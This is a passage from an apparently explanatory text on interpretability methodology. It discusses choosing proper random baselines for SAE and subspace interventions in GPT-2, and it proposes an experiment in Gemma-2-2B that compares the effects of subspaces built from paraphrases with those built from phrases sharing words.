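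The pathway matters for Son and colleagues' claim because two subspaces could have a high $E$ even if the model uses one of them in ordinary text and the other only during the experiment. This is most likely when researchers search for a direction by its effect, as they did in GPT-2. Selecting subspaces by meaning makes it less likely but does not rule it out. To look for dormant pathways, researchers can check whether the effect persists when they enlarge each subspace and whether the altered activations stay within their normal range.

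### Random directions that are too weak

A real effect can look exceptional when it is compared with the wrong control. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) re-examined a puzzling finding that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the output much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. This finding had suggested that the SAE's errors were unusually harmful.

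The random directions were equally likely to point anywhere, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. A random direction therefore mostly points where activations vary little, and the model's output is less sensitive there. Lee and Heimersheim instead generated pairs of random vectors with the same average and pattern of variation as real activations, and used the difference between the vectors in each pair as the direction. Compared with these directions, the SAE's errors in layer 6 no longer looked abnormal, although the result varied between layers.

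An earlier baseline had a different flaw. It moved the original activation $x$ towards another activation $x'$, along $x' - x$. This direction contains $-x$, so moving along it also erases some of the original content. Erasing it changed the output more than adding unrelated content did, which made the baseline look stronger than it should have.

The choice of control also affected whether SAE features appeared to have unusually large effects. For every type of SAE that Lee and Heimersheim tested, feature directions had a greater average effect than directions chosen without regard to real activations. Compared with the improved baseline, some had a greater effect and others a smaller one, depending on the SAE's design and sparsity. SAEs with fewer active features had directions with larger effects. A semantic subspace may therefore have a greater effect than an ordinary random subspace only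 because it lies where activations usually vary.

### A test for phrases

None of these experiments compares the effects of two phrases with the same meaning. Researchers could do so in Gemma-2-2B, at a layer they choose in advance, with a few hundred sets of phrases like this one:

| Subspace | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | "spilled the beans" | the target |
| $B$ | "revealed the secret" | same meaning, different main words |
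| $C$ | "spilled the coffee" | shared words, different meaning |
| $R$ | random differences between real activations | same dimension, no particular meaning |

For each phrase, they would collect the vectors at its token positions in about a hundred varied sentences. They would then subtract the average vectors of unrelated phrases with the same grammatical form, such as "painted the fence", and keep the four directions along which the resulting vectors extend furthest. The random subspaces should also account for about the same share of the activations' variance as $A$ does, so that removing them disturbs the model about as much as removing $A$.

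The researchers would then remove each subspace from the same new passages, which convey the meaning in a third way, such as "let the cat out of the bag". The new wording ensures that neither $A$ nor $B$ gains an advantage from having its own words in the test. They would record the KL divergence and the logit changes at every position after the phrase, and compute $E(A, B)$, $E(A, C)$ and $E(A, R)$. They could repeat the comparison with steering by adding each phrase's average vector to neutral passages at strengths that produce the same KL divergence.

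Two additions would connect the results to the wider question. The first would rebuild each subspace from only the last token of the phrase. If these subspaces predict effects equally well, combining several positions is unnecessary. The second would test Son and colleagues' claim across models by comparing the effect of $A$ in Gemma-2-2B with the effects of $A$, $B$ and $C$ in another model with the same tokenizer.

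The researchers would also need to know how high $E$ can be for a single phrase. They could split the sentences for "spilled the beans" in half, build a subspace from each half, and compare their effects. If these effects are no more alike than those of $A$ and $R$, the method is too unreliable to show whether similar subspaces change behaviour in similar ways.

Suppose instead that the two halves have an $E$ of 0.6, while $E(A, R)$ is 0.1. If the claim is true, $E(A, B)$ should be clearly higher than both $E(A, R)$ and $E(A, C)$. If $E(A, B)$ and $E(A, C)$ are both about 0.3, and there are enough phrases to rule out a meaningful difference, then shared meaning predicts similar effects no better than shared words do. That result would count against the claim, even if the two paraphrases have very similar subspaces.
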